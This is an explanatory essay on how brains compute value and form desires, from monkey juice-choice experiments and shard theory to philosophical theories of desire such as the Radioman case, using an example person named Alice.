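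The 61% figure for habit may be too high. According to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, other researchers had shown that planning barely increased a player's winnings in the original game, so players had little reason to plan. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found in 2020 that players who got fuller instructions relied almost entirely on planning. They also showed that someone who plans with a mistaken idea of the rules can appear to be mixing planning and habit.

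### The hidden utility function

Economists describe a consistent chooser by a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number so that she always picks the option with the highest number on average. Real people are too inconsistent to have one. Drawing on the theory of three systems, Muehlhauser suggested in 2012 that this may be because all three contribute to each choice, and that the planning system alone might behave much as if it had a utility function. People would then have a "hidden" utility function, obscured by two simpler systems that evolved first. He thought he might, on reflection, accept the planning system's preferences as his values and reject those of the other two. Whether anyone should do so is an ethical question that arises only if the hidden function exists.

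Muehlhauser was tentative about this idea, granting that nobody knew how the three systems combine or whether planning uses anything like a coherent utility function. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky found it suspiciously convenient, and worried that love and friendship might be in the other two systems.

A utility function that assigns 1 to whatever a person actually does and 0 to everything else will always fit her behaviour, but it is useless for predicting what she would want in new circumstances. For his suggestion, Muehlhauser therefore needs a function that rates outcomes in a stable way, and the planning system doesn't produce such ratings by itself. It can work out that a lever brings cheese, but something else has to make cheese worth having. For a rat, that is largely its hunger, its inborn liking for certain tastes, and what it has learned from eating cheese before. If you removed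 everything inborn from a person to isolate her planning, she might still be able to predict the results of her actions but have no basis for preferring one result to another.

Planning also relies on habit. Nobody can follow every consequence to the end, so a chess player looks a few moves ahead and then judges the position by a feel she built up over many games. Alice does the same when she imagines working as an editor. She can think through the hours and the pay, but her sense that offices are dreary probably comes from stored experience.

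Animal studies link planning and habit to different circuits between the cortex and the striatum, so the distinction has some biological basis. But some methods of valuation lie between the two. One, called the successor representation, stores which situations usually follow an action without storing how good they are. A learner that uses it will stop pressing a lever for cheese as soon as it stops wanting cheese, but if the lever now leads to a different room, it has to discover the change by experience. A brain that used such methods would have no clear boundary between planning and its other methods of valuation.

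Many psychologists assume that deliberate judgements come from planning and automatic ones from habit. If so, a person could find the preferences that come from planning by thinking carefully and ignoring her gut reactions. *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing* (Melnikoff and Kurdi, 2025) tested this assumption in three experiments with 2,572 people.

In the second experiment, players tried to grow a piglet as large as possible by running a machine on either seeds or pinecones. One fuel made the machine dispense food and the other water, and only one of these made the piglet grow. After 20 rounds, some players learned that the next prize would go to the smallest piglet. Others learned that food and water had swapped effects. Either change made the bad fuel the good one, but players didn't use the fuels again, so they couldn't form a new habit from experience. The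 researchers then measured automatic preferences with the Implicit Association Test, which infers them from how fast people sort words and pictures. The preference for the original fuel fell from 0.38 to about 0.2 after either change. In the third experiment, Melnikoff and Kurdi measured automatic preferences by how much briefly seeing each fuel affected people's judgements of something unrelated. The preference fell from 0.21 to 0.03, while people's deliberate preference for the original fuel shrank but didn't disappear.

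Earlier researchers had used two imaginary tribes instead of fuels and found no such change. Melnikoff and Kurdi repeated that version and got the same result, but they also asked players what they thought of the tribes. Players judged the tribe that first brought them points to be morally better, and they still thought so after the points reversed. Their automatic preference may therefore have reflected a considered opinion rather than a habit.

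Twenty rounds with a cartoon piglet are hardly enough to form a strong habit, so ingrained reactions may not adjust as easily. But these experiments do show that a quick reaction can include the results of planning. If Alice feels a flicker of unease when she opens the discussion site, that feeling may come from her understanding of what she will lose by spending the evening there. Muehlhauser's proposal would go wrong if it discarded the feeling just because it was automatic.

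### The price of grape juice

However many systems contribute to the choice, Alice either picks up the phone or leaves it. A popular explanation is that the brain makes such choices by converting every option to a common scale, as a shopper compares apples and oranges by price. The best evidence for such a scale began with experiments on thirsty monkeys.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, offered monkeys a choice between two drinks in varying amounts while recording from 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex. In one session with water and Kool-Aid, a monkey valued one unit of its preferred drink at about 4.1 units of the other, the ratio at which it chose each about half the time.

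Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives a simpler case, in which one unit of grape juice is worth three of apple. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe three types of cell. Some follow the value of one juice on offer, some follow the value of whatever the monkey chooses, and some indicate only which juice it chose. With values in units of apple juice, the first two types should respond to the following quantities:

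| Offer | Usual choice | Value of the apple juice on offer | Value of the chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 2 apple | Grape | 2 | 3 |
| 1 grape or 3 apple | Either | 3 | 3 |
| 1 grape or 6 apple | Apple | 6 | 6 |
| 2 grape or 3 apple | Grape | 3 | 6 |

In the last two rows the monkey gets different juices in different amounts, yet a cell that follows chosen value fires at about the same rate. The cells' responses also didn't depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it, so they seem to relate to the juice rather than the action.

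If the monkey's choices depend on a scale of value, the value of a juice shouldn't change with the alternative. In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) tested this with three juices, offered two at a time. The cells responded to juice B in the same way whether the alternative was the better juice A or the worse juice C. An animal that relies on such fixed values can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because A would have to be worth both more and less than C.

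Later experiments showed that some cells in the region combine the amount of juice with how long the monkey has to wait for it, or how hard it has to work. Male monkeys would give up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and the activity of the cells matched the rate at which the monkeys traded juice for pictures.

### From juice to money and lives

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai list human brain-scan studies that support the same conclusion. In these studies, people weighed money against food, delay or risk, or weighed the likelihood of electric shocks against their number. In one study, people made hypothetical moral choices between the number of lives at stake and the chance of a successful rescue. In all of the studies, activity in the middle or central part of the orbitofrontal cortex was related to subjective value.

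A brain region that responds to both money and food may not put them on one scale, since different cells within it could respond to each. In *Category-dependent and category-independent goal-value codes in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, McNamee, Rangel and O'Doherty therefore looked at detailed patterns of activity. In one part of the medial prefrontal cortex, valuable items produced similar patterns regardless of their kind. Lower down, separate areas had patterns that depended on the kind of item. The brain may use both a general scale of value and separate scales for different kinds of items.

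Human brain scans usually place the value signal nearer the midline than recordings from monkeys do, in an area with different connections. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggest several explanations, including differences between the species and poor scanner images of the central region.

Experiments on monkeys give fairly strong evidence that value signals influence choices, rather than being just a by-product of choosing. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, from Padoa-Schioppa's group at Washington University in St. Louis, reports that stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex with a current while a monkey considered one of two offers affected the value of that offer only. Another experiment relied on the way these cells adapt. A cell can fire only so fast, so it spreads its range of firing over the values currently on offer. If the amounts of grape juice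 vary widely and the amounts of apple juice don't, a few extra impulses represent a bigger increase in the value of the grape juice. Stimulation during both offers should then bias choices towards grape juice, and the experimenters found this kind of bias. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* found that weak stimulation could also disrupt the comparison without changing the value of either offer.

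Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also report that people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex more often make circular choices between foods, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Rodent studies conflict. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found that switching off the medial part of the region did not change rats' choices. They had earlier found the same for the lateral part. But Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that switching off the lateral part made mice choose erratically between juices.

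### Choosing without computing a value

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), the neuroscientists Hayden and Niv argued that brains may usually choose without computing economic values. By value they mean a single number that is attached to an option on its own and can be compared across all kinds of goods. They allow that people can work out such numbers when they have to, but doubt that people often do.

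Many choices don't seem to need a single scale of value. A very thirsty person picks an orange over a car, and a person who has to get across town picks the car, without either of them working out the value of both. When options are more alike, people often use shortcuts. They may compare two flats on rent, and look at location only if the rents are close. Hayden and Niv also ask why, if people did put everything on one scale, anyone would spend ten minutes choosing between brands of tuna to save less money than ten minutes of their time is worth.

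A learner can also acquire good behaviour without storing what its options are worth. For example, a program can learn by strengthening actions that turn out better than expected and weakening the others. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, it may finish with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always takes one of the best actions, but the strengths don't show that the fourth action is just as good, or that the second is better than the first.

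An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues suggests that people sometimes learn this way. Participants learned which of two options won money more often, and which of two others lost money less often. Later they had to choose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones. They tended to choose the losing option, which is a mistake in terms of value but makes sense if they had learned "pick this one" and "don't pick that one".

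Hayden and Niv think the brain recordings can be interpreted in other ways too. In a 1999 study by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, cells in the orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a food when the alternative was better and strongly to the same food when the alternative was worse. That looks more like a preference than a value. Attention, surprise and the vigour of an action also rise with value, so a signal for any of these could be mistaken for a value signal. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If cells represent amounts on a scale, an offer of two 0.05 ml drops should produce the same activity as one of 0.10 ml, even if the animal has never seen the combination. As far as they knew, nobody had run this test.

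Their deepest objection is that the signal can't be checked against anything independent. Experimenters estimate value from preferences, but attention and repetition can change preferences without changing what the goods are worth. Showing that a cell follows value and not preference would require a case where the two differ and a way to know the true value in that case, and nobody has both.

### How much the replies rescue

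Part of the answer is that cells adapt to the range of values on offer. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai argue that the cells Tremblay and Schultz recorded were representing real values, rescaled to that range. The stimulation experiments make it harder to dismiss the signals as attention or surprise, because stimulation during one offer changed the value of that offer alone. Still, most of this work used highly trained monkeys choosing among a few juices.

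Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, gives the fullest reply. He points out that the program in the juice example needs a common scale while it is learning. To decide which actions to strengthen, it has to add up rewards of every kind and compare the totals, even if it no longer uses them once it has learned. He makes a similar argument about shortcuts. People use different shortcuts for different problems, and in several experiments a model in which they learn how much reward each one brings, minus the time and effort it takes, predicted their use of shortcuts better than simpler models did. Value can likewise settle conflicts between planning and habit. The two needn't express their results in the same units if the brain can estimate which is more worth following in the circumstances.

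Sripada argues persuasively that the brain uses some common scale at some stage, and he concedes that people using a shortcut don't choose directly by value. But his defence does little to help us find out what Alice values. A scale her brain used years ago, while her habits were forming, may have left no trace except those habits. A scale for ranking methods of choosing would show how much she trusts her planning, not what she plans for.

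The total rewards in Sripada's account also depend on a reward function, which determines what counts as reward and how much it counts. In 2019 Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield asked where that function comes from, since outside a laboratory there is no experimenter to decide that juice is the reward. They suggested that animals keep track of several desired states, such as being fed or being safe, and value whatever brings them closer to those states. The value of an orange to a person would then depend on how far she was from each of her goals, and would change as she got closer to them or further away.

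### Preferences built on the spot

In experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people compared a bet with a very good chance of a small win to one with a poor chance of a large win. Many chose the safer bet but set a higher selling price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. If these people had looked up a stored value for each bet, they should have set the higher price on the bet they chose. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, and that the way of asking affects the result. For example, people pay more attention to the amount of money when naming a price and to the odds when choosing.

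Sripada replies that a common scale is compatible with such reversals. Suppose two job candidates are equally popular, one for personality and the other for hard work. If a third candidate similar to the first joins them, the first loses about half of his support and the hard worker loses almost none. In the model that Sripada favours, attention wanders between the two qualities, and evidence for each candidate accumulates until one of them has enough. When attention falls on personality, the two similar candidates share the benefit. The model uses a single scale but assigns the values during the decision, which is consistent with Lichtenstein and Slovic's view that people construct their preferences as they choose.

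Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, deny that there is any overall scale of value. They think people compare options by a standard that fits the occasion. A university, for example, compares candidates on research when it hires a researcher and on teaching when it hires a teacher. If both count, no fact about "academic quality" determines how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. On this view, value signals in the brain may show only how well an option meets the standard in use. Defenders of a common scale answer that people choose between unlike goods all the time. Walasek and Brown reply that people can do so by settling on one standard, or by counting the respects in which each option is better.

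Choosing between options by counting the attributes on which each one is better can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice has three job offers. The first beats the second on pay and colleagues, the second beats the third on colleagues and free time, and the third beats the first on free time and pay. If she counts wins, she prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. She has definite opinions about pay, colleagues and free time, but she has no overall ranking of the jobs for anyone to discover.

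### What there would be to read

If Alice's brain computes values on one scale whenever she chooses, an observer with good enough instruments could in principle learn her exchange rates, such as how much pay she would give up for a free morning. He would have to know what else was on offer, because the cells rescale their firing to the options available, and he would learn only about options she was considering. Even so, he would learn something about what she wants, possibly including trade-offs she can't put into words.

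If her brain uses a scale only while it is learning, he could find out what she tends to do but not how much she cares about the alternatives. Her strong tendency to open the discussion site would be like the program's third action. It wouldn't show whether she valued an evening of writing almost as much or far less.

If she constructs her preferences as she goes, there may be no stored ranking for him to read. She could still have lasting concerns that influence each choice, such as wanting time to write and dreading poverty, and he might learn them. But how she weighs them would depend partly on how the choice was put to her. For example, she might choose a job that leaves her mornings free over a second job, but name a higher salary for the second when asked how much would make up for losing each. Even if scans of both answers were perfectly accurate, someone acting for her would still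 have to decide which answer to follow.

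## How inborn rewards grow into adult values

Theories of learning take an animal's rewards as given, but outside a laboratory, evolution had to supply them. Rewards for sugar or warmth are easy to explain, because genes can build a sensor on the tongue or in the skin and connect it to the brain's reward circuits. Alice's concerns are harder to explain, because her genes couldn't have included a sensor for any of them. She loves novels, gets angry when her manager treats a colleague unfairly, and badly wants two or three writers she admires to respect her.

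Nor could they have wired her concept of a novel directly to a reward circuit. She built the concept from experience, and the cells that store it probably form a different pattern in her brain than in anyone else's. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Steven Byrnes compares what the cortex learns to a vast number of unlabelled data entries, each linking one numbered pattern to another. When an editor tells Alice that he liked her story, some of those patterns become active, and an inborn circuit somehow has to respond only to them. Cognitive scientists call this a version of the symbol grounding problem.

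### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes attributed the salt-starved rats' sudden interest in the lever to inborn circuits responding to learned predictions. He applies the same idea to people's social lives, starting by dividing the brain into two parts.

The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its detailed connections start out largely random, and it builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify its circuits in detail. It produces reflexes and issues the rewards and penalties that the learning subsystem learns from. It also has crude senses. Byrnes thinks a circuit in the brainstem detects anything that skitters like a spider. Such a circuit would react to a harmless centipede and miss a venomous spider that keeps still.

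Learned predictors connect inborn reactions to learned concepts. Each predictor is a small group of cells, probably in the striatum or amygdala, that receives signals from many concepts and forecasts one reaction of the steering subsystem, such as a racing heart. It learns from the difference between the forecast and the actual reaction. After a few encounters with spiders, the predictor relies on the inputs that were active each time, including the concept of a spider, so the genes do not have to specify where in the brain that concept will be.

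The forecast can then trigger the reaction by itself. If a friend says there is a spider on Alice's back, her heart races even though she hasn't seen anything. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, a value estimate is only one number, but Byrnes expects there to be hundreds or thousands of these predictors, for reactions as specific as goosebumps or crying.

If Alice is daydreaming about a singer when the spider appears, the predictor could wrongly learn to make her heart race at the thought of the singer. Byrnes suggests that the circuit that detects the spider prevents this by also forcing her attention onto the spider, which drives out the daydream before the predictor learns anything.

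### Laughter, from tickling to embarrassment

Byrnes works through a fairly simple case in *A Theory of Laughter*. He adopts an old idea, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor*, that human laughter evolved from the signals animals give in play. Young animals fight and chase each other for practice, and a signal that means "this is play" makes a mock fight less likely to turn into a real one. Chimpanzees make laughter-like panting sounds when another animal tickles or chases them, and rats chirp at a pitch too high for people to hear.

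He proposes that a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem triggers laughter when there are some signs of danger and, at the same time, stronger signs of safety. A baby whose father tickles her gets both, since the touch is startling but her father is familiar. She would be bored if there were no hint of danger and would scream if there were too much. This simple rule also explains why people who enjoy being tickled still push the hand away from their most sensitive spots.

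Suppose Alice, now an adult, forgets her host's name at a party. She has learned what embarrassment is, and her predictors treat it as a mild threat. Then she sees the host smiling, which other predictors treat as safe, and she laughs. Her genes supplied the rule that a mild threat combined with a sign of safety triggers laughter, but she learned from experience to count embarrassment as a threat and the host's smile as safe. This would help explain why people often laugh at remarks that aren't funny. Assistants of the psychologist Robert Provine listened to people talking in public places and judged that only 10 to 20% of the remarks just before a laugh were even remotely funny.

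Some evidence supports the inborn part of this story. Rats that have had their cortex removed still play much as other rats do. But Byrnes couldn't find a study that checked whether they also chirp, and he doesn't know which cells apply his rule. The Asterisk essay overstates the findings when it reports that researchers have found the circuits in tickled rats. Researchers have located a midbrain area associated with rat laughter, but not the cells that control when it becomes active. Destroying one candidate area in the hypothalamus cut rodents' laughter more than tenfold, but other experiments suggest that the area's function is defence.

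Laughter in conversation may also need a separate explanation. *The Purpose of Laughter*, a commentary on a recent review, reports that the brain seems to produce spontaneous laughter and polite laughter through different pathways. Byrnes, however, thinks people usually laugh on purpose by getting themselves into the right emotional state, which would use the same inborn circuit as spontaneous laughter.

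The rule also used to require company, partly because Provine had found that people laugh about 30 times as often with others as alone. Byrnes dropped this requirement in 2024, after an autistic reader said it didn't match their experience and he realised that his wider theory made the problem worse. He admits that he would explain away many counterexamples by saying the rule is simplified, and that a critic could fairly call this special pleading. The rule will be hard to disprove until somebody finds the cells.

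### Wanting other people to think well of us

Byrnes regards laughing, which isn't a value, as a warm-up for the harder problem of why people care about each other. He proposes an answer in several steps.

1. Alice notices a writer called Zoe, and an inborn detector for other people becomes active.
2. For a fraction of a second, Alice's brain stops attending to the state of her own body. Any feeling she now represents is likely to be one that she attributes to Zoe.
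3. A predictor that learned to recognise Alice's own pleasure responds to Zoe's apparent pleasure.
4. If Alice's steering subsystem has Zoe down as a friend, this is rewarding, and Alice learns to want Zoe to be happy. If it has Zoe down as an enemy, the effect reverses and produces spite.

The same circuit could also make people want to be liked. The inborn detector responds most strongly when somebody turns to face us, meets our eye or calls our name, and that person is usually thinking about us then. So Alice's brain rewards her mostly when Zoe seems pleased while thinking about Alice. The reward is larger when the encounter feels important, which is why praise from a writer she admires means more than praise from a stranger.

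Byrnes is very confident about the two subsystems and the predictors, less confident about the brief switch of attention, and calls the circuit for compassion and spite speculative and oversimplified at best. He doesn't know where in the brain the detector for other people, or the record of friends and enemies, would be. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the version he posted in May, also traces the sense of justice to social instincts. A reward for being liked could explain why Alice follows the norms of people around her, but it doesn't by itself explain why she would defend an unpopular colleague when this makes everyone like her less.

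### How strong the evidence is

In 2023 several groups published maps of the cell types in the mouse brain, distinguished mainly by the genes each cell uses. The cortex has huge numbers of neurons, but its regions repeat largely the same types with small variations. The hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain far more distinct types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint, adds that in the steering regions the number of types rises faster than the number of neurons, while in the learning regions it rises more slowly. We would expect this if the cortex were a general learning device that evolution could enlarge by copying, while each inborn rule needed its own circuit.

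The maps are good evidence that these deep regions contain a great deal of inborn circuitry, but weaker evidence about values. The preprint gives the example of swallowing, for which the brainstem has to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing and with what is in the mouth and stomach. Hundreds of tasks like that would require many cell types even if no circuit rewarded friendship. Byrnes is thanked in the preprint's acknowledgements for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems, so the preprint isn't an independent endorsement of his view.

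Experiments on particular circuits address the question more directly. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified cells in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and drive a lonely mouse to seek company. David Anderson's group at Caltech found other cells that combine a mouse's sexual drive with social contact to control mating. So inborn drives include social ones, at least in mice, but neither result shows how such a drive could become attached to a learned idea like professional respect.

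Patients have also reportedly felt shame or despair when doctors electrically stimulated the hypothalamus or midbrain. The current can't supply a reason for shame, such as the thought of a disappointed colleague, so these cases suggest that deep brain regions can produce a complex social emotion without the usual reason for it. However, the cases involve few patients, and the current can also affect nerve fibres that only pass through the stimulated area.

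Songbirds provide the best evidence that something learned can determine what counts as a reward. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether a note came out closer to the memorised song or further from it. Matching the older bird's song is therefore rewarding, even though no gene contains that song. When the bird sings to a potential mate, these error signals are suppressed, so they don't change the song. Still, the bird's problem may be easier than Alice's. Evolution could have set aside a particular place in the brain for the memory of a song and connected the reward circuit to it, but it is very unlikely to have done the same for novels.

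In 2012 Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman gave a program an inborn ability to detect one object making another move. The program used this cue to learn what hands look like, and then used hands to learn to tell where people are looking. This shows that a program can learn fairly abstract concepts from simple inborn signals, but not that brains use such signals to acquire values.

The findings make it likely that the brain has many inborn drives, some of them social, and that learning can extend what triggers them. Byrnes's predictors are a plausible explanation of how this happens. But nobody has yet traced such a predictor from a learned human concept to an inborn social reaction, and even the sympathetic Asterisk essay describes the theory as far from validated in its details.

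### Values as traces of past rewards

In *Shard Theory*, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) agree that genes can't locate learned concepts, but they think fairly simple inborn rewards are enough to start with. Suppose a baby happens to grab a pouch of juice and drink. The sugar is rewarding, so her brain strengthens whatever led to the reward, and she becomes more likely to grab juice when she sees it. Later she learns that things still exist when they are behind her. One day she turns round, finds the juice and drinks it, and turning round becomes part of the routine. Eventually she can make plans to get juice.

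A "shard" is a set of influences on a person's decisions that formed through similar rewards and become active in similar situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, from the Berkeley AI research centre CHAI, gives a social example. A friend's smile is rewarding, so a person's brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit. When the friend is nearby, those thoughts come back more strongly.

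On this theory, a person's values are many separate influences that depend on the situation, which fits some familiar behaviour. People avoid the sweets aisle because they know they will want sweets more once they see them. Most would ruin a good pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the price of the shoes to save a child far away, perhaps because they learned to help children by being rewarded for it face to face. The theory also explains why most people don't want an electrode in their reward circuits. The baby's brain strengthened thoughts about juice, not thoughts about reward, so she wants juice rather than reward itself.

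The Dead Sea experiment is a problem for the simple version, because no past reward could have taught those rats to run to the lever. Shame is also hard to explain. Pope and Turner discuss someone who sends a drunken text and later feels embarrassed, and they concede that they don't really understand how the brain works out the penalty. Something like Byrnes's predictors could fill that gap, so the two accounts may be compatible. They differ mainly in how detailed they take the evolved rewards to be.

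The theory can also explain too much. Nobody has a record of all the rewards in Alice's childhood, so a defender of the theory could invent a history to explain almost any of her habits.

### Values learned from other people's words

Beren Millidge, who has worked on neuroscience and AI, thinks that culture has a larger role in shaping adult values. Hunger and cold produce strong rewards and penalties, but people in rich countries seldom face either, so their inborn rewards leave many choices open. Millidge suggests that people then ask what they *should* do, and answer using a model of the world learned largely from what others say.

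The brain learns concepts such as loyalty and honesty while predicting speech and behaviour, much as it learns the concept of a chair. Ideas that people often mention together end up close together in the brain's model, and approval of one spreads to the other. This might explain why people's opinions on logically unrelated political questions tend to go together, and why propaganda can work through repetition alone. Rewards still matter, since parents praise children for showing the right values, but on Millidge's account rewards and values are only loosely linked. Alice could come to value literature mainly because everyone she grew up with spoke of it alongside things she already thought good.

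Byrnes objected that a comfortable person hasn't run out of inborn rewards, because impressing one's friends is as basic a reward as eating when hungry. He also doubted that words matter so much, since some people have trouble putting their values into words. Millidge largely accepted both points. He replied that status is directly rewarding but what earns it depends on the culture, and that he had meant "linguistic" to cover abstract concepts in general.

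The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first seemed. Byrnes accepts that a value can outgrow the drive that produced it. He thinks social drives taught him to act with integrity, but he now feels some pull to do so even when he is sure nobody will find out. Similarly, Alice may have started writing to please a teacher and now want to write for its own sake. Even if we know which inborn reward a desire grew from, we can't conclude that the desire is still a means to that reward.

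### Starting from what mammals share

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) ask what a machine that learns human values by watching people should assume before it starts. They divide human values roughly into values shared by mammals, human thinking, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the first part, they use the seven emotional systems listed by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. A machine that began with these might need fewer examples to learn the rest.

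They also hope that many conflicts over values will turn out to be shallow. If one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, perhaps the first only wants spice and the second only wants noodles, and a Thai restaurant would suit both. It is less clear that this works for deeper conflicts. Two people may both care about their children and still disagree about whether loyalty to family should come before fairness to strangers, and nothing in the list of seven would settle that.

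The list may also leave out some inborn rewards. The Asterisk essay points out that these rewards differ between species depending on what each has to learn, and that beavers, for example, might find it rewarding to pick up sticks. If humans have an inborn reward for being admired, as Byrnes believes, a machine that started from the rewards all mammals share might miss it.

### What would tell the accounts apart

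The accounts overlap, but each puts the main source of Alice's wish for respect in a different place.

| Account | Main source of the wish | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | An inborn reward for being liked, which predictors attach to particular people | A change in the inborn reaction |
| Pope and colleagues | Occasions when her writing brought smiles or praise | New experiences in similar situations |
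| Millidge | A culture that associates writers with admirable things | Long exposure to different associations |
| Sarma and Hay | Emotions shared by mammals, reshaped by thought and history | Too general to say |

Cultural differences don't help much to decide between these accounts, because all of them allow people to admire warriors in one place and novelists in another. Twin studies don't settle the question either. They find that political attitudes are partly heritable, but no gene can refer to a political party, and the genes involved might act through inborn rewards or through differences in how people learn.

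Sarma and Hay suggest that a program could one day infer goals separately from videos of people and videos of other mammals, then compare the two sets. A large overlap would support their starting point. But the same behaviour can fit many goals, so the overlap might come from assumptions built into the program.

A better test would be to study people who have heard the usual moral lessons but lack the usual inborn reactions. Psychopaths may be an example. They can often say what others consider wrong, yet they seem to care much less about it than most people do. This suggests that learning a culture's concepts isn't enough to make someone value what those concepts stand for. But a child who is indifferent to approval will also have a different history of rewards, so the evidence isn't decisive.

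The cleanest evidence would come from changing an inborn reaction in an adult and seeing what happens before she has time to learn from the change. Byrnes's theory implies that if a drug removed Alice's pleasure in approval, the prospect of Zoe's praise would lose much of its appeal at once. Shard theory implies that Alice would keep seeking praise until it had disappointed her a few times. If Millidge is right, she might still think respect was worth having and keep working for it.

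No such drug exists, but researchers could try something similar with mice. They could train a lonely mouse to press a lever that immediately opens a door to a companion. They could then switch off the hypothalamic cells that make isolation unpleasant and return the lever with the door locked. If the mouse lost interest from the first press, that would be the reverse of what the salt-starved rats did and would favour Byrnes's account. If it pressed as eagerly as before, its past rewards would better explain its behaviour.

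## What a desire is, if the brain evidence is taken seriously

Suppose neuroscientists could measure everything in Alice's brain that bears on her motives, including the rewards it registers, the rewards it predicts, her urge to check her phone and her pleasure at a finished page. They would still have to decide which of these, if any, is her desire to write. Some philosophers think brain research can settle that question, but they have reached different answers from much the same research.

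### The man who turns on radios

On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. Without the condition about belief, any tendency to bring something about would be a desire, and people who stutter would desire to stutter. Even with that condition, the theory seems too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault. The thought makes him so nervous that he serves that way, even though he doesn't want to double-fault.

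In 1993 Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. Smithies quotes Quinn's description in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*. The man doesn't turn the radios on to hear music, news or anything else. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. The theory implies that Radioman, as philosophers call him, desires to turn on radios, but Quinn and many others think he doesn't.

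Quinn thought Radioman's behaviour was baffling because he sees nothing good in what he does. The philosophers Döring and Eker reply, according to a summary in Lauria and Deonna's *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (2017), that his behaviour would be just as baffling if he did think it good to turn on radios. They suggest that he lacks the other things that go with wanting something, such as making long-term plans about it. Lauria and Deonna answer that an odd desire might still justify an act, since a woman who sincerely thought it good to turn on radios would seem irrational if she left them off. So the Radioman case is good evidence that a disposition to act isn't enough for desire, but it doesn't show what else desire requires.

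A disposition to act may not be necessary either. Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who care deeply about the local weather but can't do anything. If they can want sunshine, then wanting doesn't require a disposition to act.

### The example of water

People could recognise water as the clear, drinkable liquid in rivers long before chemists discovered that it is H2O. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) applies the same method to the mind. It starts with what desires are supposed to do, which is mainly to cause intentional action, and then looks for what in the brain does this. If that is one kind of thing, working in much the same way in everybody, then desires are that kind of thing, and what scientists learn about it is also true of desire.

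Pober's method can also require scientists to drop a word from their explanations, if it turns out to cover more than one kind of thing. In 1997 Paul Griffiths argued that anger and other basic emotions are states of an "affect program", which produces the racing heart and the typical facial expression, while more complicated emotions depend on quite different processes. If so, "emotion" covers at least two kinds of thing, as "jade" covers two minerals. Scientists would have to drop "desire" too if no single thing does what desires are supposed to do. People would presumably go on saying that they want tea, but no discovery about the brain would be a discovery about wanting in general.

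The answer also depends on the neuroscience available at the time. Carolyn Morillo used a similar method in 1990 and concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure, because she took the release of dopamine to be pleasure. Berridge's dopamine-depleted rats still licked their lips at sugar, which is strong evidence against equating the two.

### Desire as reward

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argued that the brain's reward system is a cause of both pleasure and action. He concluded that the reward system is the hidden nature of desire and that pleasure and action are only its usual effects, just as being clear and drinkable are only the usual signs of water. Arpaly and Schroeder built a theory of moral character on this idea in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On their account, to desire something for its own sake is for your brain to treat it as a reward in the technical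 sense.

Their example is Juan, who is learning to dance. His partner moves towards him, he steps back to match, and his partner smiles. If the smile makes Juan's brain release a signal that strengthens whatever led to the step, then the smile was a reward and Juan, in a sense, wanted it. He probably wanted it as an instance of his partner's approval, which he wants for its own sake.

Juan's desire for approval is a lasting arrangement in his brain that makes any representation of approval help produce the learning signal. It isn't the burst of activity itself, since he still wants approval when he is asleep. The arrangement also has to work independently of any link between approval and some further reward. Otherwise, a monkey whose dopamine neurons fire at a light that predicts juice would count as wanting the light for its own sake.

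This theory can explain what is wrong with Radioman. He is disposed to turn on radios, but if his brain doesn't treat a playing radio as a reward, he doesn't desire one. A Radioman whose brain did produce the reward signal, but who still felt nothing and saw no point in turning radios on, would be a harder case.

### Marge and the frog legs

Marge has never eaten frog legs, and the thought of them disgusts her. She tries some at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host. She loves them and orders them whenever she can from then on. Did she want frog legs before her first bite?

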